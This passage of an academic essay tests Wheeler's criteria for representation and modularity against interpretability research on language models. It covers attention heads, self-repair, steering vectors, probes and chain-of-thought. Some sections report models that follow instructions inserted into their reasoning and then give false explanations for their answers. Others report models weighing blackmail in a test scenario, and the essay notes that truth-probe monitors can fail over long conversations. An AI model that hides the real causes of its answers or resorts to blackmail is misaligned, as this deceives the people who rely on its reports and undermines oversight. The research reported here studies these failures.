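Wheeler's modules don't have to be encapsulated, so this gap doesn't prove him wrong. The France experiment shows that the network can look up a capital, a language and a continent from the same message. But either three separate circuits or one large population might do these lookups, so the experiment doesn't identify modules even in his weaker sense.

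The study's best candidates for modules are certain attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. The researchers scored heads by how strongly and faithfully they copied J-lens directions, and called the top 1% in the middle layers broadcast heads. In one experiment, they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Switching off the broadcast heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, switching off the broadcast heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

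These heads are parts that researchers can find again, and their job seems to be relaying information. But the researchers chose the top 1% as a cut-off, and the heads may not work as a unit. In a reply published in Anthropic's collection of outside experts' responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that the scores are averages, so each head might copy only some of the J-space's contents.

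Butlin and his co-authors accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, but question whether these form a unified stream, in which representations compete for entry and affect later processing through shared mechanisms. They might instead be a mere set, with some accessible because they help with arithmetic, others because they help with creative writing, and little interaction between them. Butlin and his co-authors find signs of a stream but aren't convinced that there is one. They also suggest that language models may consist of many circuits of varying complexity, in which case it is unclear what "global" broadcast would mean, since there would be no fixed set of modules for it to reach.

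The method may exaggerate some of the structure. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next MLP layer amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and took this as a sign of broadcasting. But the J-lens selects directions by their effects on later activations, so we would expect it to find influential ones. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues describe this selection more precisely in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026). Roughly, the lens favours directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. They take no position on whether such directions must belong to a global workspace.

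This criticism doesn't explain the swap results, because a direction could have a large effect on the output without making the model give the right capital, language and continent for China. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in his commentary that he and two junior researchers replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. But on some of the prompts they examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the order of steps may be less clear in that model.

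Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he is not persuaded by all the finer claims about its structure, which matter most for modules. He expects a concept to have a consistent direction when many circuits produce and use it, much as programmers agree on a standard interface between parts of a program. If only one circuit produces a concept and one other uses it, the two may share a private code that the J-lens misses.

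On this view, a language model would have producers and consumers in Wheeler's sense, but they would be circuits that share units. The J-lens shows some of what these circuits pass to one another but very little about the circuits themselves. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so the producers are still unidentified.

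## Whether a part keeps its role when the context changes

The broadcast heads in Claude would be good candidates for modules only if they did the same job from one text to the next. Wheeler worries that continuous reciprocal causation may prevent parts from doing this. In that case, a researcher could still find the same parts again, but could not recognise them by their job.

### The two clauses in a transformer

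Wheeler's definition has two clauses: many components determine one another's contributions, and those contributions may change radically over time.

During a forward pass, in which a transformer processes a text once, earlier layers affect later ones but not the reverse. Likewise, a token's activations never depend on later tokens. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) accordingly treat the network as a causal graph without loops. If a researcher changes one layer, every earlier layer stays unchanged.

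Taken literally, the first clause might still fit a middle layer, since earlier layers affect what it contributes, and it affects what later layers contribute. But Wheeler also mentions simultaneous interactions and feedback loops, and a single pass has no feedback loops.

The model does form a loop when it writes. It produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so the last layer's output at one step can affect the first layer at the next. All influence from higher layers back to lower ones goes through that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. The two directions of influence also alternate, whereas a governor's arms and its engine affect each other continuously.

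Transformers meet the second clause much more easily. For each token, an attention head calculates how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, and then adds up information from them in those proportions:

head's output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the information from one token and each w is its weight. Training fixes the procedure for calculating the w's, but their values depend on the text. When processing the word "bank", an attention head might draw mostly on "river" in one sentence and on "loan" in another, and so add different information to the same word.

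A recurrent network, like the one that Mante and colleagues trained on the monkeys' task, fits the first clause better. In a simple version,

new activations = f(W × input + U × previous activations)

where W and U contain the weights and f is the units' fixed rule. If U connects unit 1 to unit 2 and unit 2 back to unit 1, each keeps influencing the other from step to step. The network also feeds back all its activations, not just one chosen token. This didn't stop researchers from studying such networks. Barez and colleagues recall that Jeffrey Elman used principal components analysis in 1991 to follow one network's activations from word to word.

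### Which property the argument needs

The two clauses therefore describe separate properties. A single pass of a transformer depends heavily on context but has no reciprocal causation. Two units that each switch the other off are an example of the opposite case. Whichever unit is on keeps the other off, so the pair stores a yes or a no until a strong input flips it. The units determine each other's activity at every moment, but each keeps the same role throughout.

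Wheeler's argument relies on context-dependence. He thinks the loss of "distinct and robust causal-functional roles" threatens representation. Parts can lose these roles even in a system without loops if what they do changes with the context. So Wheeler's argument could still apply to a transformer, even though its layers run in a fixed order.

The kind of context-dependence a part has also matters, since Wheeler accepts that the fly robot's map is a representation even though it depends heavily on context. In a digital heating controller, the comparison routine turns the heater on at 18 degrees if the target is 20, and leaves it off if the target is 17. The routine responds differently to the same temperature because the target is a second input, but it does the same job in both cases.

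For a neural network, however, this defence is too easy. The weights of a trained network stay the same, so each part always computes some fixed function of whatever reaches it:

output = f(input, context)

One could therefore say that any part has the stable role of computing f, however complicated f is. A description of the role is informative only if it is much shorter than a list of what the part does in every context, and if it also holds in contexts that were not used to write it.

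### What happens when a part is missing

McGrath and colleagues found that when part of a language model is removed, that part's job often still gets done. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a model with 32 layers, 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output for other prompts. For each layer, they compared how much it directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer with how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output.

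In most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though later layers may also have relied on that layer, which would have made the fall larger. Some later attention layers contributed more, and later MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. They were also fairly regular. At layer 23, a linear relation between the layer's contribution and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance.

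In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested language models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, removing one attention head at a time. If, for example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. They found such self-repair in models of several sizes and families. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

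Some of this repair happens without any other part changing what it does. Before its last step, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair, although they regard the figure as rough.

The best evidence that roles are unstable comes from units that compensate when another part of the network is removed. Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens where the network compensated most, they listed the ten units that contributed most to the compensation. No unit appeared on the list for more than 16% of these tokens. This suggests that no single unit consistently compensates for that head, and that the units that do so vary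 with the prompt.

A unit can compensate for a missing part without changing its own role. Suppose one part adds x to a token's score and a later unit subtracts 70% of whatever that part added, for a net gain of 0.3x. If a researcher removes the first part, the later unit subtracts nothing, so the score falls by only 0.3x, not x, even though the unit followed the same rule throughout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different units may suppress different kinds of token. That would give each unit a stable role, but it is still a conjecture.

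The evidence for stable roles is better for heads that copy names. In sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, some heads copy the right name to the end, and "backup" heads take over if a researcher removes those main heads. Researchers first thought these were two different kinds of head. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names in other text when nothing is missing, and that they start copying names when a researcher gives them the activations that the main heads normally read. All of this fits one rule, which is to copy the name unless an earlier head has already done it.

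Removing a part can also put a network into a state that no text would produce, so self-repair may reveal little about what the parts normally do. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar effect in intact networks. They compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Across about 100,000 tokens, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, meaning that each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added.

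When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more, and when they reduced it, the next layer opposed it less, in an almost linear relation. The correction was also selective. Among the strongest directions in a layer's contribution, the next layer cancelled many almost completely (values near −1) and strengthened others by about half (values near 0.5).

A layer may delete what the previous layer wrote. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer proposing features and the next using the context to reject the unsuitable ones, rather than as evidence that what a layer writes has no settled significance. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". Both layers would then have stable roles. This interpretation also fits the finding that the number of corrections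 per token rises by about one for every thousand tokens of earlier text.

The researchers didn't test this proposal directly, and the regularity of the corrections only partly supports it. They calculated the cancelled and strengthened directions separately for each case, so the results don't show that a given layer always rejects the same kinds of thing. "Reject whatever doesn't fit" is short enough to count as a role, but we can predict little from it without knowing what will fit.

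### One direction in many inputs

If a direction in activation space has a stable role, pushing the activations along it should have a similar effect in different inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that steering vectors, which push activations in this way, often carry over to new prompts, but that for several concepts a reasonable change of wording makes them fail.

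Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering backfires. They used the model Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer:

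steering vector = average of (activations with matching answer − activations with other answer)

The researchers calculated each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others by adding it to the activations at layer 13. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

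These directions may change their role from question to question, but some of them may never have been parts of the network. In the sets where steering worked badly, the differences that were averaged pointed in scattered directions, and the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped. An average of scattered vectors needn't correspond to anything the network uses. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture the behaviour.

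A direction might also have a stable role that its name misdescribes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to the activations of a small Gemma 3 model. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

This vector is badly unreliable as a direction for correctness, but in both cases it strengthens whichever answer is ahead, taking the model's existing preference as its input from the context. Results from probes support describing it as a direction that strengthens the preferred answer. Yu and colleagues trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred. On two sets of questions, these probes then picked out correct answers better than a baseline that used the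 probabilities of the answers' words. The vector's reversal was found in one model on two sets of questions, so the rule may not hold elsewhere.

Other directions fail because their effect depends too little on the context. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task. When the researchers kept the task but changed which label stood for which answer, the models without steering followed the new labels. The effect of steering did not reverse to match, and part of it remained tied to the original label. That part is very stable, but it amounts to promoting a word rather than representing a task.

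The same work found that the vector for the task had a larger effect than the other directions tested in Llama, but not in Qwen. In Llama, the task vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four other directions of the same size had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task vector scored 0.54, and three of the other directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A researcher who tested only the task vector in Qwen might have credited it with a special role, even though several other directions worked just as well.

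### Directions that drift during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning as a model's context grows during a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B general yes-or-no questions, each with a true or false answer already filled in, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer to tell true answers from false ones.

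When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the first probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may have been tracking only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that its direction had to separate true from false answers in both cases.

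They then replayed two conversations to the model. In one, a language model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. After each, they calculated the probe's margin for a set of questions:

margin = sum over questions of (score of true answer − score of false answer)

For general questions, the margin stayed positive throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative, so the probe now rated the false answers as more factual. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

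| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | 0% |

If the direction's role is to mark what is true, it doesn't keep that role. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a monitor that uses it to catch false statements could fail in the conversations that matter. They also point out that researchers who interpret sparse autoencoders usually assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text.

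But the changes have a pattern. When the model played both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the side it was arguing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even though one was about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits the idea that the model is playing a role. On this view, the direction could consistently mark what the current character would treat as true, while the conversation determines which character that is.

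The role-playing account explains the probe's results well, but it fits the researchers' steering experiment less easily. That experiment used a different direction, taken from just before the model answers, that normally made the model more likely to say yes. It still did so after the conversation about consciousness, but after the one about chakras it made the model more likely to say no. A new character might well give different answers, but that alone doesn't explain why the direction's effect would reverse.

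The two experiments also used activations from different positions, so the steering results don't establish whether the model uses the direction that the probe found. The probe has passed Harding's test for information but not the one for use. Its direction might have drifted away from whatever the model uses to keep track of facts. That would be a fault in the probe rather than a change in one of the model's parts.

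### Measuring whether a role holds

The dispute over whether parts keep their roles would be easier to settle with a measure of how well a description of a part's role holds in new contexts. The following measure is the author's own proposal.

A researcher first intervenes on a part in one set of contexts and records the effects. From these, the researcher writes a short rule that predicts the effect of the intervention. The rule may refer to the context, as long as one can check the relevant fact before intervening. The researcher then makes the same intervention in new contexts and calculates

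S = 1 − [sum of (actual effect − predicted effect)²] ÷ [sum of (actual effect)²]

where both sums run over the new contexts. A rule that predicts every effect exactly scores 1. A score of 0 is no better than predicting that the intervention will do nothing, and a negative score is worse than that.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A steering vector changes the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Rule A is that the vector always raises the correct answer by 2 points, and rule B is that it raises whichever answer is ahead by 2 points. The researcher tries both rules in four new contexts:

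| Answer ahead before steering | Actual change for the correct answer | Rule A predicts | Rule B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Correct | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −3 | +2 | −2 |

The squares of the actual changes add up to 18. Rule A's squared errors add up to 42, so it scores 1 − 42/18, or about −1.33. Rule B's squared errors add up to 2, so it scores about 0.89. The vector has a fairly stable role, but not the one that rule A describes.

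A low score for one rule therefore doesn't show that a part has no stable role. Wheeler's worry would be justified if no short rule scored well. Researchers would have to agree in advance on how complicated a rule may be, much as they do for probes, because a rule that copied the whole network would score 1 for every part. They should also report separate scores for small changes of context, such as a reworded question, and large ones, such as a long conversation. Self-repair can hide a part's own effect, so it would help to run each test twice, once with the later layers free to react and once with their outputs held fixed.

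The score is a matter of degree, which fits Wheeler's view that modularity decreases gradually as continuous reciprocal causation increases. It measures only whether a part's role stays recognisable across contexts. The metal strip in a simple heater would score very well because it always responds to temperature in the same way, but it represents nothing by Wheeler's other conditions.

A researcher could also use the measure to test the role-playing account of Gemma. They might start with a rule based on the conversation about consciousness, that pushing along the steering direction makes the current character more likely to say yes. That rule would score below zero in the chakras conversation, where the push had the opposite effect. Anyone defending a stable role for the direction would have to find a rule that predicts this reversal and show that it works in new conversations.

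## Whether representations must lie inside the system

A rider can get from Aix to Ghent by remembering the directions, by following road signs, or by letting the horse take a road they both know well. Gallagher (2007) adapts this example from Haugeland in *Body Language*, a review of a book by the philosopher Mark Rowlands. The remembered directions are an inner representation and the signs are outer ones. On the familiar road, the landscape guides the horse and rider without representing anything.

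Wheeler claims only that representations are usually inside the agent, not that they must be. His neural assumption allows for exceptions such as road signs, which he calls "friendly interlopers into what is largely an inner sanctum", though he adds that a theory that regularly counted external things as representations wouldn't be good enough.

Wheeler's two conditions, arbitrariness and homuncularity, don't mention location. A shopping list that one person writes and another takes to the shop meets both, because it has a producer and a consumer and could be in any language they both know. So the neural assumption, not either of these conditions, keeps most representations in the brain. Wheeler also thinks that something can belong to a cognitive process without representing anything, and he leaves open whether minds extend beyond the body.

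### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that representations can lie outside the system comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

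Clark and Chalmers then apply this to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. We explain Inga's walk by what she wanted and what she already believed, and they think the same explanation works for Otto. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men's beliefs differ although their brains don't.

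Not every notebook would qualify. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, can easily get information from it, and trusts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this feature is necessary.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of it. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa also think a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't derive from social convention. Ink marks mean "53rd Street" only because English speakers use them that way, but what a group of Otto's neurons means doesn't depend on convention.

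Clark replies that people sometimes reason by picturing overlapping circles, and that only convention makes these circles stand for sets with shared members. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention explains the meaning of circles on paper, but the mental image may get its content in some other way. Nobody could have pictured a car before cars were invented, but that doesn't make the picture's content conventional. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against Adams and Aizawa, and notes that they accept extended cognition as a logical possibility.

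The charge about coupling isn't quite fair, because Clark and Chalmers argue from the notebook's role and not just from Otto's attachment to it. The demand for underived content is harder to answer. But even if Adams and Aizawa are right, they have shown only that the notebook isn't part of Otto's mind. The entry still stands for the museum's location, guides what he does, and can be wrong, as Twin Otto's is. So it is a good example of an external vehicle whether or not Otto's mind extends to it.

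### A batsman's eyes

Rowlands goes further. Gallagher quotes his claim that the "vehicles of representation do not stop at the skin". Rowlands means that some bodily movements, such as a pianist's finger movements, are themselves representations.

*Action, representation, and the myths of the giving* defends the same view and explains the motive for it. Some theories try to replace inner pictures of the world with active exploration, as when someone feels a bottle by moving a hand along it. If the movements are actions in the ordinary sense, they depend on intentions, which already have content, so the theory hasn't explained representation. If they are mere movements, they have causes and effects but can't be right or wrong about anything. Such a theory therefore needs movements that represent in their own right.

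The paper's example comes from a study of cricket by Land and MacLeod (2000), who recorded the eye movements of three batsmen facing balls at 25 metres per second. Each batsman watched the ball leave the bowling machine, and then his gaze jumped ahead to where it would bounce. The least skilled took at least 200 milliseconds to start the jump, which would be too slow for faster balls. Batsmen don't intend these jumps or know that they make them. The paper argues that the jumps nevertheless carry information about the ball, have the learned function of tracking it, and can go wrong. It also requires that a representation can occur without its object and can combine with other representations.

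Gallagher doubts that such movements can occur without their object. A batsman can repeat the movement later without a ball, but it is then a different act because it no longer helps him hit anything. Gallagher also suggests, half jokingly, that the word "representation" explains too little here to justify the effort of defending it.

The batsman's eyes go to a place the ball hasn't reached, so something must have predicted the bounce. If a brain state did, then the error may lie in that state when the eyes go to the wrong place, even though the batsman didn't intend the movement. The movement also fits the arbitrariness criterion poorly, because any substitute would have to bring the same patch of ground into sharp view.

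### A can left as a marker

The simulated robot Robby uses its surroundings in a way that is harder to classify. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013) took Robby from a book by Melanie Mitchell and evolved it again for their paper *Evolution and Modularity*. Robby has to collect soda cans scattered over a 10-by-10 grid. It sees only its own square and the four next to it, and has no memory. Each square can be empty, contain a can or be a wall, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible views. Robby's whole controller is a list of 243 rules, each giving the action for one view, such as "move north" or "pick up".

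The researchers evolved these lists much as the Sussex group had evolved its robots' controllers, scoring each list by how well it collected cans. After about 800 generations, the best evolved lists began to outperform a human-designed one, eventually scoring about 480 points to its 440.

Some of the best Robbys moved off a can without picking it up, which looks foolish but can help them collect more cans. Suppose there are cans in Robby's own square and in the squares to its west and east. If Robby picks up the middle can and goes west for the next one, it can no longer see the eastern can and has no memory of it. If it instead leaves the middle can and collects the western one first, it can still see the middle can, so it goes back, sees the eastern can again, and collects both.

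Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe the can as a marker that lets Robby "remember" the others, but they don't discuss Wheeler's conditions. The case for arbitrariness is fairly good. A flag could mark the square just as well if Robby could see flags and had suitable rules for them. The substitutes would be alike in distinguishing the square from an empty one. On the other hand, Robby's rules make it return to the can as it would to any other can nearby. It finds the eastern can by seeing it, not by working out that the marker means there is another. If the can has any content, it is probably closer to "come back here" than to "there is a can to the east".

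Homuncularity is a bigger problem. Robby didn't put the can there, although one could count leaving it as producing a signal. The same list of rules governs the leaving and the return. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found that the marker strategy has no rules of its own and is a collection of slightly different habits for different situations. Robby also has another strategy, in which it follows the walls and turns inwards when it detects a can. Changing part of either strategy alters how well the other works, so nobody can change them independently. Even adding a few random walls to the grid made the score collapse.

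We can change one of Robby's rules on its own, but the effect on the score depends on the other rules. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen think we understand a system only if we can predict what such changes would do, so they require parts that we can alter separately. They allow that a person working with a computer might still understand Robby, because the computer could follow consequences that the person can't. They don't claim that brains are like Robby in this respect.

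By Wheeler's conditions, the can probably isn't a representation, although it does a job we would normally give to memory. Being outside Robby doesn't disqualify it. Otto's notebook is outside Otto too, but writing an entry and reading it are separate tasks, and we can change the entry without disturbing either ability.

### Robots without inner correlates

In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey writes that his group can demonstrate robots with mental states that match no identifiable state of their controllers. He thinks an explanation of these states has to include the robot's surroundings and what it is doing in them. He compares the states to a clock's running fast, which is not a state of any cog or spring, or of the whole mechanism at any one instant.

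While Robby collects the western can, we might say that it hasn't forgotten the eastern one. But its rules never change and it stores nothing, so the only trace of the eastern can that affects what it does next is the can it left behind. Someone who studied only the controller would find no state that corresponds to remembering.

Harvey's own robots are less clear evidence. He mentions some that relearn which landmarks lead to a goal and one that adapts to an upside-down view of the world. He reports that analysis typically finds no module for perception or planning, but he doesn't work through a case to show that the inner correlate is missing. Many of the robots' controllers are recurrent networks, whose activity can preserve traces of the past. As with the monkeys that judged colour and motion, there could still be a pattern across the whole network without a dedicated part. Supporting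 the claim would require searching the controller's activity for the state, failing to find it, and then showing that the controller and its surroundings together determine it.

Harvey also has another reason for doubting inner representations, which is that he thinks a symbol always represents something *to* someone. A network therefore contains representations only if an observer divides it into modules that communicate, and there are usually many ways to divide it and little reason to prefer one. This is close to Wheeler's homuncularity condition, except that for Harvey the observer chooses the modules.

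### Reasoning written as text

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them. The 340 is already in its written output when it works out the 68.

In an ordinary transformer, anyone with the weights and the complete text could recompute all the activations. Nothing else has to be kept from one token to the next, so the text could serve as the model's entire memory, although a person might not be able to read everything from it that the model can. The written 340 meets Wheeler's conditions better than Robby's can does, because one run of the network produces it, a later run can use it, and "three hundred and forty" might have worked equally well. But, as with activations, only an intervention can show whether the model uses what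 is written.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences at the start of models' reasoning. They used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The inserted text told the model to leave this item out, either for a hostile reason (hatred of humans) or for a milder one (propagandists have misused Einstein's name). These are the shares of answers that still included the item:

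| Model | No insertion | Hostile reason | Milder reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The request was the same each time, so the inserted text caused the change. In a smaller case study, the position of the text also mattered. The model attributed the instruction to the user when the researchers put it in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when they put it in the reasoning.

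Text can also influence physical decisions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) examines a model that reasons in words about what it sees and then chooses where to go. Replacing the reasoning while keeping the image and instructions the same changed the decision. The paper argues from a second intervention that the model follows the reasoning's conclusion rather than just copying phrases such as "turn right". These two explanations are hard to tell apart when the conclusions contain the direction words.

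A model can also use reasoning that another version of it wrote. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an exchange of complete reasoning texts between versions of a model from an earlier and a later stage of training. Reading the later version's text instead of the earlier version's raised the earlier version's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the later version's by 4. This shows that text can carry information between networks with different weights, much as a notebook can be used by more than one reader. It doesn't show that the models followed every step, because finished reasoning may already contain the answer.

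### When changing the text changes little

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine models, cut it off at one of five points, and altered it in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from its own altered reasoning eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight attempts. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

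The models did respond to changes in the text. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning, as models wrote things like "wait" and "let me check" and repaired the reasoning. The original problem and most of the earlier steps also remained, so a model could work out the lost step again. The experiment shows that a single step is often replaceable, but not that it does nothing.

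Paraphrasing is the most interesting of the seven changes for arbitrariness. Von Recum and colleagues had another model reword all the reasoning so far while keeping its content, and compared 100 of the results with the originals by hand. The reworded reasoning was shorter, contained fewer expressions of doubt, and led to fewer correct answers. Perhaps words like "wait" have a function that the paraphrase removed, in which case the two texts didn't carry the same information. Or perhaps the models depend on a familiar style. Wheeler could accept that too, since he allows the reader of a code to change along with the code, but it would mean we can't freely swap one wording for another in the model as it is.

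An edit may also have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares ways of replacing sentences in the reasoning of models given the chance to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model or context changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point changed its plans more often. The artificial sentences often read as out of place, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. The instruction about Einstein was also artificial, but it came at the start and gave a direct order, which may be why it worked so well.

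These results bear on whether the text could be part of a model's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense. Like Otto's notebook, the text is always available while the model works. But Otto trusts his notebook automatically, whereas the models often question what they find in their own reasoning. The models in the Einstein experiment did treat the inserted sentences as their own, though they had never accepted those sentences before. Clark and Chalmers leave open the similar question of whether Otto would believe something that another person had added to his notebook.

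### What the text leaves out

Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had omitted the item. Depending on the model, the models acknowledged the inserted text in 1% to 18% of cases after the hostile reason and in 14% to 71% after the milder one. They usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues report that directions associated with sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models gave these explanations. The explanations left out the cause of the answers, but the active directions don't prove that the models intended to deceive, because a direction's name can misdescribe its role.

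The reasoning itself can mislead in the same way. In *Thought Branches*, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the models did, even when the models generated the sentences that replaced them, so it would probably be wrong to read such a sentence as the motive for blackmail. A model can also use an intermediate concept without writing it down, as Claude did with "spider" when it gave the number of legs of an animal that spins webs.

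Some models pass on their intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them out. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that transplanting a whole sequence of these vectors from one problem to another moved the model's answer towards the answer to the first problem. Transplanting written steps had a weaker effect, perhaps because a model can more easily reject text that is obviously about a different problem. Because models that reason in vectors leave no written record of their steps, researchers have to study the vectors.

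For models that do write, studying only the activations at the current token could be just as misleading. While a model computes 17 × 4, a probe of those activations might find no trace of 340, although the model can still retrieve it from the text. Researchers could test the text and the activations separately by changing the written 340 to 350, or by leaving the text alone and altering the activations through which the model reads it. If the model uses the number, either change should turn the final answer from 408 into 418. If only the change to the text works, the researchers have probably not found the right activations. If only the change to the activations works, the model may be detecting the error in the text and recomputing the number.
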